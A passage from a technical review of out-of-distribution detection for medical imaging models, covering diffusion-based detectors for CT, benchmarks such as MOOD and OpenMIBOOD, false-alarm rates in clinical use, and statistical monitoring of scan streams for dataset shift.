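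The figures in the table come from two diffusion models, one trained on pathology images for the colour collections and one trained on kidney tissue for the greyscale ones. The team fitted only the last step, the comparison with normal scores, to each collection. For blood cells, the pathology model did slightly better (0.896) than a model trained on blood cells (0.886), and retraining approached the pathology model's level only with about 10,000 healthy images. A small hospital could therefore use a model trained elsewhere. But a model trained on everyday photographs reached only 0.597, and one trained on a mixture of all the colour collections reached 0.775, so a larger and more varied training set can make detection worse.

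This also changes what the score measures, because a network that was never trained on images of blood cells has not learned their distribution. Its output summarizes the image, and the validation scores define what is normal. None of the twelve tests isolated a change of scanner or hospital. The near-OOD tests often treated disease as the thing to flag, but a detector that screens scans for a diagnostic model should not flag a scan because it shows disease.

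### When the scanner has not measured the whole image

A CT scanner records X-ray projections from many angles, and a computer reconstructs an image from them. Using fewer angles reduces the radiation dose but provides too little data to determine the image uniquely. A diffusion model can fill the gaps with plausible anatomy, but if the patient is unlike those in its training data, it may generate normal tissue where there is disease.

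Detection by reconstruction error compares a reconstruction with the original image, but in sparse-view CT there is no original, only a few projections. Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, looked for a substitute. They made a rough image from the projections with filtered backprojection, the standard method, then noised it to 12 levels and denoised it. They could then compare the result with the rough image, compare its simulated projections with the real measurements, or turn the simulated projections back into a second rough image and compare that with the first. Each comparison can be made with or without the measurements guiding the denoising, which gives six candidates.

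Comparing projections worked well as long as the measurements steered the denoising. But steering also pulls the reconstruction towards the measurements, so if they are informative enough, the model reconstructs an OOD image well and the error falls. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues responded with a weighting that reduces the effect of very informative measurements, but it made detection worse in some other cases. All their images were handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. For example, they trained on 4s and tested on 6s, 7s and 9s with 4 to 18 projection angles. The study is therefore a proof of concept and provides no evidence about patients.

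*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) measures how far the measurements move a diffusion model from what it would have generated by itself. The score is the divergence KL(p(x|y) ‖ p(x)), where p(x) is the distribution the model has learned and p(x|y) is the distribution of images given the measurements y. For a single pixel with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 and measurement noise of variance 0.25, the score equals 0.32y² plus a constant, so a measurement of 1 contributes 0.32 and a measurement of 4 contributes 5.12.

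For a real image, the program estimates the divergence while it reconstructs the scan, by taking a weighted sum of the squared sizes of the corrections that the measurements impose at each denoising step. A small tumour hardly changes the total for a whole abdomen, so the program keeps separate totals for square blocks of the image. It also includes only some of the denoising steps, because a diffusion model forms large shapes early and fine detail late.

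The team trained on abdominal CT scans from a collection of 40 potential liver donors with healthy livers. They inserted a realistic synthetic liver tumour into each of 100 test images and simulated scans with 24 angles. The table gives AUROCs for the tumours.

| Score | Flagging the whole image | Locating the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.535 | – |
| DiffPath, an earlier trajectory method | 0.368 | – |
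| CutPaste, given the true image | 0.505 | 0.441 |
| SimpleNet, given the true image | 0.504 | 0.592 |
| Divergence without blocks or time window | 0.602 | 0.856 |
| KLIP | 0.776 | 0.878 |

Every earlier method failed to flag whole images containing tumours, including two that used the true image rather than 24 projections. KLIP scored 0.776, which is a real improvement but still low for routine use. For locating the tumour, KLIP added little to the plain divergence, which treated each pixel as its own block.

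Kheirandish and colleagues describe KLIP as free of calibration data, but they tuned the block size and time window by adding artificial stars to the same 100 images to which they later added tumours. Tuning on the tumours instead raised the whole-image AUROC for tumours from 0.78 to 0.87 but lowered it for stars from 0.86 to 0.68. The best settings therefore depend on the fault, which a hospital does not know in advance. The team also acknowledges that the measurements were simulated with the same scanner model used for reconstruction, which favours the method. A real scanner never matches its model exactly, and the mismatch would itself affect the reconstruction.

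### Real stents in a synthesis model

Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model on scans with real implants, though for a different purpose, in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Their model turns a plain CT of the abdominal aorta into the image a contrast injection would have produced. The training data, from Oxford, contained no stents. The external data came from 61 patients at five hospitals in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium, and 18 of the patients had a stent.

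The program generates the contrast image up to 400 times with different noise, dropout patterns or network weights, depending on the method, and treats more variation between the versions as a sign that the input is more OOD. Five of the six ways of producing this variation separated slices with stents from slices without, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training features reached only 0.43 to 0.44. All the slices came from outside hospitals, so a new site alone can't explain the separation. The 1,575 stent slices came from only 18 people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 1,575 independent slices. Ou and colleagues found that the variation was not always highest on the stent itself.

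### OOD images that are easier to denoise

Reconstruction detectors assume that a model restores familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The 40.2% result for squared error on house numbers contradicts this. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why the assumption fails and shows that better training would not solve the problem.

Let p be the training distribution and q the foreign one. The best possible denoiser for p returns D_p(x_t), the average of all the training-type images that could have produced the noisy image x_t. D_q does the same for foreign images. The detector has only D_p, so its error on a foreign image x is

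x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

Squaring this and averaging removes the cross term, because x − D_q averages zero for any given x_t. The first part leaves the error that even a denoiser made for foreign images would commit. Subtracting the error of D_p on its own training distribution gives the gap between foreign and familiar images:

Δ(t) = [error of D_q on q − error of D_p on p] + average of ‖D_q − D_p‖² over q

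The bracketed term, the denoisability gap, compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each by its own ideal denoiser. It is negative when the foreign images are easier. The last term measures the mismatch between the denoisers and can't be negative. Detection requires Δ to be positive. If the foreign images are easy enough to denoise, the negative gap outweighs the mismatch, Δ becomes negative, and the detector ranks the foreign images as more normal than the training images.

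The earlier case of a foreign distribution with half the variance illustrates this. Suppose normal pixels have variance 1 and foreign pixels variance 0.5, both with mean zero, and the detector denoises from step 250, where ᾱ_t is about 0.39. The ideal error is 0.610 for normal pixels and 0.379 for foreign ones, so the denoisability gap is −0.231. The mismatch adds only 0.045 to the foreign error. Even with a perfect model, the detector therefore measures an average error of 0.610 on normal pixels and 0.424 on foreign ones.

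To test whether trained networks behave this way, Javid and colleagues trained an extra diffusion model on SVHN and used it in place of D_q. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the training set, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the negative denoisability gap. The sum of the two terms was within 8.3% of the observed difference in error, so the explanation fits these two pairs closely. They were the two worst cases in the benchmark.

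In medical imaging, these detectors are likely to miss scans with less detail than usual. Images from a scanner that produces smoother pictures, or a badly underexposed film, may be easier to denoise than the training images and so appear especially normal. Flagging unusually low as well as high errors would catch some of these scans, as the typicality test does for likelihood, but it would miss images whose two terms happen to cancel.

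### The added sensitivity score

DUO keeps the reconstruction error and adds a second measurement, the denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Suppose training pixels are always −1 or 1, and a foreign pixel is always 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot recover the original value and outputs something close to 0, so the foreign pixel has almost no error and the training pixels have an error of about 1. But a small change in the input alters the output most when the input is near 0, and less when it is near −1 or 1. The sensitivity therefore identifies the foreign pixel even when the error does not.

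This is based on an identity due to Miyasawa, which states that the rate at which an ideal denoiser's output changes with its input is proportional to the variance of the clean images that could have produced that input. Javid and colleagues prove that when the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the foreign data lie halfway between them, this variance is higher for the foreign data at every noise level except zero noise and pure noise.

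The method measures sensitivity at a layer inside the network, because later layers can cancel the signal. It perturbs the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the layer's features change, and sums the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of those changes, which capture the strongest responses. It uses the layer that best separates normal images from rotated and flipped copies of themselves, so no OOD images need to be collected. The final score is a weighted average of the standardised error and sensitivity.

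The theory does not cover the inner layers, and the second score does not help in every case. In the example with half the variance, the ideal denoiser multiplies its input by the same number everywhere, so its output is equally sensitive for all pixels and the second score adds nothing.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the 12 pairs in the main test. EigenScore, the strongest earlier method on average, uses the variance of the denoiser's output.

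| Trained on | Foreign images | Graham and colleagues' method | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

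DUO had the best average and took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore and 3.62 for the method of Graham and colleagues. The comparison is slightly unfair to the latter method because it ran with only 350 network evaluations, and Graham and colleagues had already measured a loss in performance at 637. DUO remained close to chance for CIFAR-100 against faces, where DiffPath reached 0.887.

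Javid and colleagues cite medical imaging as a motivation but tested no clinical scans. Their datasets contain photographs, house numbers, faces, textures and simulated robot movements. The closest to medical images are microscope images, which served as the out-of-distribution images for a model trained on human faces.

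## Comparing detectors on medical benchmarks, 2020 to 2026

Developers often test a new detector on images they chose themselves, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of other detectors. A benchmark tests every detector on the same normal and OOD images, using the same measure of success. Since 2020, medical benchmarks have moved from unrelated photographs and artificial faults towards real changes of scanner, disease and organ, and the top-scoring detectors have changed as the tests have changed.

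### Three reasons to reject an image

*A benchmark of medical out of distribution detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) distinguished three uses for a detector: rejecting incorrectly prepared images, images with a disease or artefact absent from the training data, and images unrelated to the task, such as a picture of a cat. Cao and colleagues compared 16 detectors, half of them post-hoc, on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides.

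Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) give this account of the study in *OpenMIBOOD* and criticise the study's choice of test images. A hospital is unlikely to send a photo of a cat to a chest X-ray model, so detecting one is little evidence that a detector would be useful there. Most of the tests also used only one OOD collection or had no near-OOD images. A detector tested on a single collection can succeed by recognising something peculiar to it, such as its borders or compression, and still miss the same fault in images from elsewhere.

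### Hidden anomalies in the MOOD challenge

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), first held in 2020, keeps its test anomalies hidden from entrants. In 2023, entrants received 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans for training, plus a few toy examples. Their programs had to score how abnormal each scan and each voxel (a pixel of a three-dimensional image) was. The test data include artificially damaged scans and scans showing medical conditions absent from the training data. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, results varied widely between types of anomaly, and no entry was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

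The test faults are secret, so entrants can't tune a detector to them, but they can guess how the organisers make them. The 2021 winner cut pieces out of normal scans, pasted them elsewhere and trained a network to outline the pasted pieces. Such a network has an advantage if the hidden faults resemble the pasted pieces, but may lose it on faults that real scanners produce.

*Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) describes a two-stage entry. The first stage counts how many voxels have each brightness. A sphere of constant brightness, like those in the toy examples, adds a spike to this histogram, and the program flags any spike more than four standard deviations above the training average. Scans without such a spike go to a diffusion model based on the method of Graham and colleagues, but with a single noise level, step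 200 of 1,000. The program compares the reconstruction with the scan using SSIM and flags the scan if any voxel of the smoothed comparison crosses a threshold.

The team tested the entry on normal scans to which they had added defects. It detected blur and uneven brightness easily but did much worse on stretched anatomy, swapped blocks of tissue and black slices. It raised no false alarms on normal brain scans and flagged about 4% of normal abdominal scans.

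The first stage can't detect two swapped blocks because swapping them doesn't change the histogram. It ignores pure black because every scan has a black background, so it also can't detect a black slice. The diffusion model misses swapped blocks too, because it processes one slice at a time and a misplaced block still has the texture of normal tissue. Huijben and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't account for anatomy and recommend three-dimensional models.

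### Intensity histograms against deep detectors

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, built 13 tests, seven from real scans. They trained one network to outline lung nodules on CT and another to outline vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the balance nerve, on MRI. The out-of-distribution scans came from other scanners, patient groups and body regions, and the team also simulated faults such as patient movement.

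One study compared six published detectors with its own simple method, Intensity Histogram Features. This method converts all scans to the same voxel size and brightness range, turns each into a histogram, and compresses the histograms slightly. It then measures the distance from a new scan's histogram to the nearest one in the training set. It uses no neural network. An early version came second in MOOD 2022.

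The table gives each detector's FPR95, the percentage of OOD scans it accepted as normal. SVD compresses the segmentation network's features and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. The pasting network combines the best MOOD entries of 2021 and 2022. "Volume" is the size of the region the segmentation network outlined, and "entropy" measures how uncertain the network was about that region.

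| OOD scans | Histogram | SVD | Pasting network | Volume | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, head | 0 | 0 | 12 | 53 | 56 |
| CT, liver | 51 | 13 | 56 | 84 | 78 |
| CT, Covid-19 patients | 54 | 75 | 51 | 82 | 87 |
| CT, other scanners | 88 | 89 | 73 | 86 | 83 |
| MRI, healthy people | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 85 |
| MRI, other scanners | 0 | 0 | 15 | 74 | 89 |
| MRI, simulated movement | 0 | 58 | 73 | 94 | 91 |
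| Average of all CT tests | 43 | 42 | 36 | 79 | 78 |
| Average of all MRI tests | 8 | 21 | 41 | 60 | 83 |

Averaged over CT and MRI, the histogram accepted 25% of OOD scans, SVD 31% and the pasting network 38%. A histogram contains no information about shape or position, so its success means that many of these OOD collections can be told apart from the training scans by brightness alone. The effect was stronger on MRI, probably because CT values have a fixed physical scale and MRI brightness does not.

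Tumour volume also separated the healthy brains perfectly, although it does not measure scan quality. Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend trying such simple detectors on any new benchmark to check whether a trivial difference is enough to separate the scans. They also found that the pasting network did best on patches of artificial noise and blur, which resemble the faults it was trained on but nothing that a real imaging process produces. It accepted only 11% of CT scans with such patches, but 88% of MRI scans with simulated k-space noise, a fault that scanners do produce.

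### Mahalanobis distance and ViM

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan's features are from the training average, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. The features can be a histogram or the numbers inside a network. If φ(x) is the feature vector, μ the average over the training images and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

M(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

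Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because high values often occur together in the training data and a high value very rarely occurs with a low one.

For a classifier, developers usually fit a separate mean for each class, with a shared Σ, and use the smallest distance. Estimating Σ reliably requires enough training images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that performance depends strongly on which general vision model supplies the features.

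ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a feature measurement with the energy score. It first finds the directions in which the training features hardly vary and measures the length r(x) of the part of φ(x) that lies along them. A factor α puts this length on the same scale as the largest logits. The result acts as the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and images rank in the order of

V(x) = α r(x) + E(x)

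where E(x) is the energy computed from the ordinary logits. Take the earlier artefact whose energy of −9.00 made it look more normal than an ordinary radiograph at −6.01. If α r(x) is 12 for the artefact and 6 for the radiograph, their ViM scores are 3.00 and −0.01, and the artefact now looks more OOD, as it should. Using r(x) alone gives a detector called Residual.

### The design of OpenMIBOOD

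Gutbrod and colleagues modelled OpenMIBOOD on OpenOOD, an established benchmark of photographs. OpenMIBOOD contains 14 datasets, grouped around three classifiers from different fields of medicine.

| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Dividing cells, lookalikes or other tissue, on pathology slides | Instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery | Healthy brain or Alzheimer's disease, on T1-weighted MRI |
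| Covariate shift | Two other imaging devices | Medium or heavy smoke | T2-weighted MRI, another scanner |
| Near-OOD | Cells from other cancers, in humans and dogs | Other instruments, including surgical robots operating on pigs | Stroke, glioma, CT of the head |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, needle samples from the breast | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

A later version of OpenOOD counts images with a covariate shift as normal, because it also scores models on how well they handle such images. Gutbrod and colleagues instead want detectors to flag them. They argue that hospitals need to know when a new scanner is in use, because they often have too little training data to make a model robust to it.

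They tested 24 post-hoc detectors and ranked them by AUROC on near-OOD images, averaged over the three classifiers. The top-ranked detector, MDSEns, combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network. The table shows eight of the 24 detectors, with AUROCs in per cent.

| Rank | Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MDSEns | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
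| 2 | ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| 3 | Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| 4 | Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| 11 | Energy with ReAct | 57.40 | 48.38 | 70.23 | 58.67 |
| 17 | Softmax confidence | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| 22 | Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| 23 | Largest logit | 56.58 | 40.17 | 49.47 | 48.74 |

The six best detectors all use features, and five use only features. The energy score performed slightly below chance on average. Its performance was almost the same as the largest logit's, which fits the earlier finding that the two values are nearly equal.

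On photographs, by contrast, detectors based on logits or probabilities tended to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the explanation to future research, but they suspect that medical images form more compact groups in feature space because they vary less and have fewer classes. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the pathology and surgery images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet.

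### Robotic instruments that looked like a grasper

The surgical videos show how an energy score can fall below chance. The PhaKIR classifier was trained to recognise several instruments, including the grasper, which surgeons use to hold tissue. Its mean confidence was 79.07% on normal images it labelled "Grasper" and 94.04% on near-OOD images it gave the same label. The near-OOD images come from robotic surgery on pigs and contain instruments that were not in its training data.

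The features of the unfamiliar instruments lay mostly near those of the grasper, and the classifier seemed to use that label for instruments that clearly belonged to no other class. The unfamiliar instruments therefore had high logits and low energy, so the energy score ranked them as especially normal. Its AUROC on this collection was 14.38%.

The Mahalanobis distance reached 94.81% on the same images. It can flag an image that is closer to "Grasper" than to any other class but unusual in a direction where training features barely vary. A detector that scales all feature vectors to the same length and measures the plain distance to nearby training images does not account for this variation, and it reached only 40.92%.

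The other classifiers made similar mistakes. The Alzheimer's classifier gave stroke patients' scans nearly the same "healthy" outputs as its own test scans, so no score based on those outputs could separate the two groups well. On OASIS-3, softmax confidence, temperature scaling and a form of entropy have identical AUROCs because, with only two classes, all three depend only on the larger probability.

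### The winner and its validation data

The 96.14% result for MDSEns is higher than a hospital could expect. MDSEns weights the distance from each layer, using logistic regression on normal and OOD images to fit the weights. In this benchmark, the OOD images used for fitting came from the same near-OOD collections as the test images. Other detectors also used these examples to choose their settings, but MDSEns learned directly from them which layers separate those collections from the normal images.

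The headline figure also depends heavily on covariate shift. The near-OOD cells in MIDOG come from seven sources, including the one used for the hardest test. Five of these differ from the training slides in imaging equipment or staining as well as cancer type, and MDSEns scored an AUROC of at least 98.95% on each. The slides from the other two came from the same institute and scanner as the training slides, with the same staining, and differed only in cell type. There, MDSEns scored 71.50% and 73.78%. These were the best results of any detector, but they are far below the headline figure, and they are the better guide to detecting an unfamiliar disease on a familiar scanner.

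Unlike the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, MDSEns uses the network's early layers, where a change of scanner is more likely to show. Gutbrod and colleagues connect this with the success of histograms in Vasiliuk and colleagues' study.

Smoke gave stranger results, with MDSEns reaching an AUROC of only 45.67% on medium smoke and energy only 23.74%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that smoke often appears away from the instrument, in parts of the image that have little effect on the classifier's output. That would explain AUROCs near 50%, but not ones far below. The choice of test frames may explain the lower scores. All 427 normal test frames come from one operation that was not in the classifier's training data. The smoky frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied its training images, so they may have resembled those images more than the normal frames did.

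The small number of sources also makes the other results less certain. The normal test images for MIDOG are 251 crops from only five slides. A detector that assigns high OOD scores to one of those slides would lose several points of AUROC for a reason unrelated to the OOD images.

### Generative detectors and vision-language models

All 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD attach to a trained classifier, so the benchmark did not test generative models of the images. Vasiliuk and colleagues had also left out autoencoders and GANs, because reconstruction methods did substantially worse in the MOOD 2022 challenge than networks trained on artificial faults. This result is limited evidence against reconstruction methods, since the challenge relies partly on artificial faults.

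Later work has only partly filled the gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* compares generative detectors on near- and far-OOD medical images, but its images and classes differ from OpenMIBOOD's, so its scores can't be compared with OpenMIBOOD's. Lotfi and colleagues use a normalizing flow to model a classifier's features rather than the images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports new results on OpenMIBOOD and repeats the warning about MDSEns.

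Vision-language models can also be used as detectors. They place images and text in a shared space, so a program can compare a scan with written descriptions of the known diagnoses and flag it if none fits well. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such models in three medical fields, using eight detection methods and both semantic and covariate shifts. According to a reviewer, no method was best throughout, but MCM, which scores a scan by how strongly it matches the closest description, stood out.

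Ju and colleagues also replaced short descriptions with layered ones that mention the organ, the type of image and the appearance of the lesion. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions and clinicians checked them. The gains were inconsistent, and detection of everyday photographs sometimes got worse. Ju and colleagues reply that their training with a few examples helped most with covariate shifts, which matter more to a clinic. A conference meta-reviewer asked them to add established detectors in future, such as the latent diffusion method from Graham's group.

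### Learning from example outliers on lung CT

RF-Deep, the random-forest detector from *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, gives a different ranking from OpenMIBOOD. It works with a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. RF-Deep takes four cubes of tissue around the predicted tumours and passes each through the network's encoder, which produces 1,488 features per cube. A forest of 1,000 decision trees then uses these features to estimate the probability that the cube comes from an OOD scan. The scan's score is the average over its cubes.

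Each cube is randomly offset from the centre of a predicted tumour but still contains it, so on an OOD scan the detector examines tissue that the network has probably misclassified. The network outlined at least one "tumour" on nearly 90% of OOD scans. When it outlines nothing, there are no cubes to score, and RF-Deep's developers suggest treating the missing outline as a warning.

The developers tested 140 normal scans against two near-OOD collections showing other chest conditions and two far-OOD collections of the abdomen. Radiomics refers to hand-designed measurements of shape and texture, which they fed to the same kind of forest with the same example outliers. In the last row, the forest had no examples from the collection it was tested on. Values are AUROCs in per cent.

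| Detector | Pulmonary embolism | Covid-negative chest | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 88.59 | 89.30 | 95.80 | 93.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.30 | 84.50 | 99.20 | 99.20 |
| Radiomics with forest | 88.70 | 91.30 | 96.20 | 96.10 |
| RF-Deep | 95.80 | 93.30 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| RF-Deep, unseen type of outlier | 91.20 | 91.00 | 99.80 | 100.00 |

Energy did better than the Mahalanobis distance on both near-OOD collections, the opposite of the result in OpenMIBOOD. Feature-based detectors therefore don't always beat logit-based ones on medical images. The task, the network and how the program combines scores over a scan all affect the ranking.

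RF-Deep's lead depends partly on having examples of the outliers in advance. Without examples of the tested type, its advantage over energy on near-OOD scans shrinks to 2.6 and 1.7 points. The paper claims that its confidence intervals do not overlap with those of any competitor, but several overlap. On the Covid-negative scans, for example, the interval is 89.90% to 96.00% for RF-Deep and 84.98% to 93.04% for energy. The difference on pulmonary embolism is better supported.

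### False alarms when irregular scans are rare

AUROC gives normal and OOD images equal importance, however many there are of each. In a hospital, nearly all scans are normal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are irregular, and a detector catches 80 of them while flagging 5% of the 9,900 normal ones. Then 495 of its 575 alarms are false, so only 14% are real. If only 10 of the 10,000 scans were irregular, the same detector would catch 8, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

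A detector that catches 80% of irregular scans at a false-alarm rate of 5% would be strong by the standards of the field. If the scores of regular and irregular scans follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC would be about 96%, as high as that of the winner of OpenMIBOOD. For half the alarms to be real, with 80 of the 100 irregular scans still caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

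Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain far more OOD images than normal ones. In OpenMIBOOD, the average OOD collection is 3 times as large as the set of normal images for OASIS-3, 24 times for MIDOG and 59 times for PhaKIR. At the PhaKIR ratio, 99.9% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that normal images outnumber OOD images in clinical use. They report precision once with OOD images as the target and once with normal images, and combine the two results so that a good one cannot hide a poor one. On MIDOG's near-OOD cells, energy scored 94.06% when OOD images were the target and 9.37% when normal images were.

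Their FPR95 figures are also more relevant to workload than the paper suggests. The figures must be shares of normal images flagged, because the MIDOG values are whole multiples of 1/251 and there are 251 normal test images. By that reading, catching 95% of near-OOD images would mean flagging 12% of normal images with MDSEns, 49% with ViM and 92% with energy. The paper instead describes the threshold as accepting 95% of normal images.

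Detectors can also rank differently by AUROC than at the threshold a hospital would use. In the study by Vasiliuk and colleagues, the pasting network had the best average FPR95 on CT but came sixth of nine by AUROC. On CT scans from other scanners, its AUROC was 51%, close to chance, yet it accepted fewer of these scans than any other detector. It probably gave some of them very high scores and many others unusually low ones.

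### Detecting a shift or detecting an error

A hospital may want to flag every scan that differs from the training data, or only those the diagnostic model gets wrong. Both aims require flagging a knee scan sent to a chest model, since any diagnosis would be meaningless. The aims can conflict when the scanner or the patient group changes.

In the segmentation results of Vasiliuk and colleagues, the histogram detector flagged a much larger share of scans when a change of scanner did little harm than when it made the network fail. On MRI from other scanners, the network's average Dice score fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, but the detector flagged all 105 scans. A department using it would have had to check every outline, though most were probably good. On CT from other scanners, Dice fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but the detector accepted 88% of the scans, or about 740 of 841.

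Healthy patients are another example. The schwannoma network's Dice score on healthy brains averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.36. These figures are consistent with a network that correctly marked no tumour in about 85% of patients and drew a false one in the rest. The histogram detector flagged nearly all of these patients. This counts as a perfect result on the benchmark, although most of the alarms would have been for correct outputs. Vasiliuk and colleagues themselves suggest penalising detectors for rejecting correct predictions.

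Segmentation networks also make errors on ordinary scans. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found several failures among in-distribution scans, especially for kidney tumours and Covid-19, while networks still segmented some shifted scans well. A shift detector cannot be expected to flag a difficult but typical scan. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) proposes using distance from the training features to flag unreliable predictions, which works only to the extent that distance correlates with error.

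Error detection is the better aim for deciding whether a clinician should trust the model on a particular scan. Shift detection is still useful because it needs no record of the model's mistakes and can reveal a new scanner or a wrong setting before anyone has labelled the new images. It also stays valid when developers replace the diagnostic model, as long as the detector does not use that model's features. A shift alarm should lead someone to check the model's performance rather than assume its outputs are wrong.

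A fair evaluation of shift detection tests changes of scanner and disease separately, as in the two hardest MIDOG tests. Normal test images should come from many patients whose images were not used to develop the classifier or the detector. Developers should set the threshold using only normal images, and the final test should exclude every type of OOD image used for tuning.

Testing error detection requires a correct answer for every test scan, shifted or not, and a definition of failure, such as a wrong diagnosis or a Dice score below 0.7. The detector has to rank failures above successes. Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 100 scans and the hospital can send 20 scans to a clinician. Choosing them at random would leave about 8 errors among the 80 accepted scans, an error rate of 10%. If the hospital sends the 20 scans that the detector ranks highest and only 2 errors remain, the rate falls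 to 2.5%. The hospital can weigh that reduction against the extra work.

Pooling hospitals can make such a test misleading. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 scans at one hospital and on 50 of 100 at another. A detector that gives every scan from the first hospital one score, and every scan from the second the same higher score, has an AUROC of 78% for failures. Within either hospital its AUROC is 50%, because it cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model gained from pooling in the same way.

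*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) avoids this by ranking scans separately within each site. It computes Mahalanobis distances to a set of labelled reference cases. For one of its two scores, it overlays the predicted outline on the scan and feeds the combined image to DINOv3, a general vision model, giving more weight to features from the outlined region. This score can respond to a bad outline even when the scan is otherwise normal. On prostate and hippocampus MRI from several sites, both scores were competitive with two other methods, one that compares outlines from several networks and one that aligns each scan to reference scans.

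## Monitoring a stream of scans for dataset shift, 2018 to 2026

Some shifts are too small to detect in a single scan but detectable in the average score of a few hundred. Suppose a new scanner raises every OOD score by 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores follow a normal distribution. A random scan from the new scanner then scores higher than one from the old scanner only 56% of the time, so a single-scan detector does little better than chance. The average score of 400 independent scans has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same shift moves it by four standard errors. An alarm set at three standard errors above the old scanner's mean would catch the shift about 84% of the time.

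This calculation assumes that the hospital knows the normal average exactly. If that average also comes from 400 scans, the shift is 2.8 standard errors instead of four. The calculation also assumes that the scans are independent. Four nearly identical views from each of 100 patients carry about as much information as 100 scans, so the shift would be two standard errors.

Monitoring does not replace single-scan scoring, because one odd scan hardly moves an average.

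### Comparing a recent window with a reference set

A monitoring program keeps a reference set, such as the images developers used to validate the diagnostic model, and compares it with a window of recent scans. It first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, which may be OOD scores, features from a network or the diagnostic model's outputs. A two-sample test, which does not require diagnoses for the new scans, then checks whether the two sets of numbers differ by more than chance would explain.

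For one number per image, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Karimi and colleagues used on pixel values. Its statistic, the largest gap, is

Z = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

where F(v) is the share of images with a value of v or less. If 50% of reference images but only 40% of recent ones score below 1.2, the gap at that point is 0.10. With 500 images in each set, a gap of about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level. The test can also detect scores that spread out while their average stays the same.

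A program that tests 32 features separately has 32 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature's p-value must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This raises the required gap from 0.086 to about 0.12, so the gap of 0.10 is no longer significant.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once, so it can detect a change in how they combine. It uses a kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. Its square is

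MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the window − 2 × average k between them

Suppose two reference images have feature values of 0 and 1, two recent ones have 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.37 and the average similarity between images from different pairs is 0.10, so MMD² is 0.53. To test whether this value is unusually large, the program shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The shift is significant at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original.

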